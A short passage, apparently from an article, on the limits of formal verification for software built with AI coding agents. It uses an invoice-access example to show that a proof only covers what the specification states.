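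Livshits worries mainly about the person using either system. Someone who builds software by describing it to an agent tends to accept whatever changes the agent proposes, but would now have to confirm a formal specification, resolve ambiguities and judge failed proofs. Unless the whole process is automatic, this person becomes its most likely point of failure. A model could write the specification instead, but if that specification lets any logged-in customer download any invoice, the proof will succeed and Alice will still receive Bob's invoice.

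Formal verification is therefore most attractive for small components with clear rules and serious consequences, such as a function that checks signatures or permissions. Korda and Evron also suggest using it alongside OpenAnt for critical components. Even for these components, the proof covers only what the specification includes. For example, a proof that the invoice endpoint compares the owner with the logged-in customer does not rule out a default signing key that lets Alice log in as Bob.
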